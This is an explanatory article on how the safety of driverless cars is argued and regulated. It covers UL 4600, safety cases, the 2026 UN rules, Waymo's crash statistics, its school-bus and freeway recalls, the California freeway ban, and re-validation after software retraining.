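UL 4600, a US standard for evaluating autonomous products, calls for such decisions. It was first published in 2020, and Koopman led the drafting. The standard requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it, but sets no pass mark and prescribes no particular technology. Much of it consists of prompts, which are hazards and mistakes to consider. The developer must address each one or explain why it does not apply. The standard also requires safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim still holds in service. For example, a claim that the cars enter closed lanes at most once per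 1,000 closures is false if the indicator exceeds that rate, even if the cars have not yet hurt anyone. US federal law does not require companies to follow UL 4600.

### Can a safety case confirm what its authors already believe?

Leveson, who ran the multi-version experiment with Knight, argued in 2011 that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She wanted analysts to look for ways it could be unsafe.

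The loss of a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft gives her argument some support. It caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had written a safety case for the type. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that people widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. The company had left about 40 percent of the hazards open.

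Abandoning safety cases would not remove this bias. Boeing's hazard assessment for MCAS was part of a conventional certification process, and it too depended on a convenient assumption about pilots. With a written argument, a critic can at least see which assumption to attack. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have proposed that safety cases also record "defeaters" (reasons why a claim might be false) and the answers to them. Recording defeaters helps only if somebody who wants to find them has access to the evidence.

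### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo published its approval method in 2025 in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*. The paper sets out twelve criteria for a new software release, including predicted collision risk, performance in collision-avoidance tests, compliance with traffic rules and cybersecurity. Waymo's own staff review the results and decide whether to release the software.

In some tests, Waymo compares its software with a model of a driver who is unimpaired and watching the conflict. This is a stricter standard than average human driving, which includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver.

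Waymo distinguishes this release procedure from its safety case, which examines whether the procedure is adequate. The published criteria let outsiders see what kinds of risk the company considers, but outsiders cannot repeat the decision because the paper leaves out most of the numerical limits and the results for individual releases.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for fully automated driving in two texts, because countries approve vehicles in different ways.

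| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying agreement | 1958 agreement on type approval | 1998 agreement on common technical rules |
| How it takes effect | An authority approves the system before sale, and other countries that apply the regulation accept the approval | Each country decides whether to write the requirements into its own law |
| Who checks compliance | The approval authority and its technical service | Whoever does so under national law, which can mean self-certification |
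| Typical users | EU countries, Japan, the United Kingdom | The United States, Canada, China |

The two texts share their main requirements, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) summarise. For a robotaxi company, they would work roughly as follows:

1. Auditors examine the company's safety management system, meaning how it finds hazards, decides on releases and deals with incidents over the whole life of the product.
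2. The company tests the car in simulation, on a track and on public roads. Simulation can cover thousands of variations of a pedestrian stepping out. Track tests repeat a few of them with dummies and help show whether the simulator is credible. Road tests expose the car to traffic that nobody scripted.
3. The company combines the results in a safety case for the entire driving task.
4. Once the cars are in service, the company monitors them and reports on their performance. Each car also stores safety-relevant data for investigators.

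The new rules contain few tests like those in NHTSA's emergency braking standard. According to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria. This approach suits driving, which involves too many situations for a fixed list of tests to cover, but it gives the authority much more to judge.

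Under the 1958 agreement, one authority can approve a car for the roads of many countries. At a meeting in January, Switzerland asked whether the draft's requirement that authorities be competent also applied to countries that simply accept approvals from others. The British representative answered that it applied only to countries that grant approvals. A country that grants none may therefore have little expertise of its own to question a safety case.

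Regulation 185 is unlikely to apply before early 2027, because the 1958 agreement gives countries six months to object to a new regulation. UN News had reported that the rules would enter into force in about a month. China plans a national regulation that adds more detailed provisions to the global text. The US representative said in January that the United States would publish the draft for public comment.

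### What counts as unreasonable risk

Both UN texts require the system to pose no unreasonable risk. ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk as risk that society's moral standards make unacceptable in a given context, but it sets no numerical limit. The UN forum also wants the car to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, without quantifying "competent".

Suppose drivers in a city average 3 injury crashes per million miles, including 0.3 that involve a pedestrian or cyclist. Attentive, sober drivers average 1.8. A robotaxi averages 2.4, including 0.45 that involve a pedestrian or cyclist.

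| Possible meaning of acceptable risk | Does the robotaxi meet it? |
|---|---|
| Fewer injury crashes than the average driver | Yes, 2.4 against 3 |
| No more injury crashes than an attentive, sober driver | No, 2.4 against 1.8 |
| No group of road users worse off | No, 0.45 against 0.3 for pedestrians and cyclists |
| No remaining hazard that the company could reasonably remove | It depends on what the remedies cost |

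The competent-driver standard is closest to the second row, but an authority still has to decide how good a competent driver is, and whether to accept extra danger to cyclists if the total is low. The list of those the car should protect is also unsettled. In May 2026 an expert from Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of other road users. Some other experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group deferred the question to a later meeting.

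### The United States and California

US federal law uses the same phrase to define the safety-related defects for which NHTSA can order recalls. No federal standard covers automated driving as a whole, and a company does not need a safety case if its cars meet the existing vehicle standards.

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, but not how many miles their cars drive. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for other companies.

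States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. In California, a company needs one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test cars without a driver and another to deploy them. The Public Utilities Commission separately regulates paid rides. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The DMV can restrict a permit if it finds the cars unsafe, without waiting for NHTSA to establish a defect.

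### Waymo's first 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas without a human driver. In September, Waymo called the resulting safety data "unequivocal".

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 percent fewer |
| An airbag inflates in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 percent fewer |
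| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 percent fewer |

The first row corresponds to about 182 injury crashes, compared with 1,023 predicted by the benchmark. The last row is less precise because it compares about 3 crashes with 58, so allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent. The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 predicted, but 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with 169 predicted. All these figures count crashes regardless of fault.

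Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it must send to NHTSA. The human benchmark uses police records and mileage from the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weights the benchmark toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and it raises the human injury rate because NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

Both adjustments are reasonable, and both favour Waymo. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the benchmark would be 2.56 and the reduction 74 percent. The choice of location matters most in San Francisco, which accounts for 30 percent of Waymo's miles but 54 percent of the crashes the benchmark predicts for human drivers. If the San Francisco benchmark were double what it should be, the overall reduction would be about 76 percent.

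Electrek notes that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8 percent of human crashes, and slower crashes injure fewer people. Critics also point out that the benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars and does not adjust for the time of day. Waymo answers the point about old cars with a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90 percent fewer injury claims than recent human-driven models.

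Waymo's cars would be only as safe as the benchmark drivers if the comparison overstated the human drivers' injury-crash rate by a factor of 5.6. None of the known criticisms would explain an error nearly that large. They cast more doubt on the exact figure of 82 percent than on the finding that the cars have fewer injury crashes than people do on these streets.

A study by IIHS researchers, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), supports the same conclusion. The researchers started with 1,692 federal crash records from several companies and removed duplicates, incidents on private property and events that were not really crashes, which left 736. They read each description and judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22 percent of these crashes to the police, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles.

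Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 percent below that of human drivers, and its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent below. The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4 percent higher than for human drivers, but the sample was small. Waymo's own analysis gives 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but it covers different years and kinds of crash than the IIHS comparison. The IIHS comparison also uses average rates for whole urban areas, without extra weight for the busy districts where Waymo drives.

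Teoh and colleagues still had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures and their own judgement about each crash. They think reading every crash description will be unsustainable as fleets grow.

Neither comparison covers freeways. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles to analyse, and too few miles overall to draw statistical conclusions about deaths.

### School buses and closed freeway lanes

In late 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars because they could pass school buses that were flashing their red lights. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo said it had updated every car by mid-November 2025.

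The violations continued, and on 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the repair was complete.

Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes followed a similar pattern. The company paused freeway rides in May 2026 and filed a recall in June after its cars entered closed work zones more than a dozen times. Some had driven past signs marking the ramps as closed, as CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports. Waymo resumed freeway service later in the year. Between 1 October and 9 November, its cars were involved in eleven more incidents with closed lanes, according to recall documents described by Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two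 Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covers Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits.

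Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide. The cars still use ordinary streets, and Waymo still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the restriction. The DMV has given no date for lifting it.

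On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and by 30 November Waymo's only remedy was still to keep its cars off freeways. The other concerns police officers directing traffic at intersections. It followed a collision involving a Waymo car that had obeyed an officer's signal before something blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

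Waymo emphasises that the eleven freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but that is too few incidents to be reassuring. Even if each had a 24 percent chance of injuring someone, there would be about a 5 percent chance that none of the eleven did.

The ban is consistent with the low crash rate, because the published comparison leaves out freeways and a car that enters a work zone without hitting anything does not add a crash. A safety case based only on crash rates would therefore have missed the problem. Counting entries into closed lanes would have revealed it before anyone was hurt.

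### Approving a change

Aircraft manufacturers must report certain failures to the FAA, generally within 24 hours of confirming them. If the agency finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive, which legally requires operators to inspect, repair or restrict the aircraft, often by a deadline. The 2025 A320 directive required airlines to return to an older version of the software.

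A manufacturer that wants to change an approved design must also show that the new version complies. A change that could appreciably affect characteristics such as the aircraft's reliability or operation counts as major and needs formal approval. For software, engineers use traceability to identify which work to repeat.

US carmakers can change their software without getting permission. If the change corrects a safety defect, the company must file a recall, even if the cars download the correction overnight, but NHTSA does not approve the correction in advance. Waymo finished installing its update for police hand signals on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

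Countries that use type approval regulate software updates more strictly. UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to have an audited process for updates and to work out whether each one affects an approved system. If it does, the manufacturer may need to have the approval extended before sending the update to customers' cars.

Quick updates can remove a known hazard within days, while a long approval process leaves the hazard on the road unless the authority also restricts the vehicle. But quick updates also let a company release a fix before it has good evidence that the fix works. Waymo's updates for school buses and closed lanes did not prevent further incidents.

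### What to show again after retraining

After retraining a network, a developer cannot use traceability to work out which tests to repeat, even if the new training data cover only school buses. How much of the earlier evidence still applies depends on what that evidence was about.

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Strength and redundancy of brakes and steering | Still valid if the hardware and the demands on it are unchanged |
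| Proof of a separate monitor and backup | Still valid if the new network stays within the proof's assumptions |
| Detection and prediction errors | Measure again, separately for each important condition |
| Simulated driving | Run again with the whole system, including past incidents |
| Running time on the car's computer | Measure again if the network's size or structure changed |
| Crash record of earlier versions | Useful background, but not a measurement of the new version |

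An update can reduce the total number of failures and still introduce new ones. Suppose the old version fails 100 of 10,000 scenarios and the new one fails 80. If the old version handled 50 of those 80 correctly, the update has corrected 70 failures and introduced 50. Engineers need to examine the 50 new failures, because they could all involve wheelchair users or stopped school buses.

Retraining one network can also disrupt another part of the software. In the example of the parked vans, the planner brakes when the predicted chance exceeds 10 percent. If the old predictor gave 12 percent in some situation and the new one gives 8, the car will no longer brake there, even though nobody has changed the planner.

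A cautious company releases the new version to a few cars first. This catches frequent problems, but it is a weak test of crash rates. At Waymo's average of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a new version should have about 7 in 10 million miles, and one that was twice as dangerous should have about 13. If the company treated 12 or more crashes as a warning, it would get a false alarm about 4 percent of the time and miss the dangerous version about 31 percent of the time. Waymo's figure for 271 million miles combines many releases, so readers can't tell from it whether the latest one is worse.

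Specific behaviour is easier to check. By the rule of three, about 3,000 independent encounters without a violation would show, with 95% confidence, that a corrected car illegally passes fewer than one stopped school bus in 1,000. The encounters should include buses that are partly hidden, buses on the far side of the road, and cases where the car has already stopped and must stay stopped.
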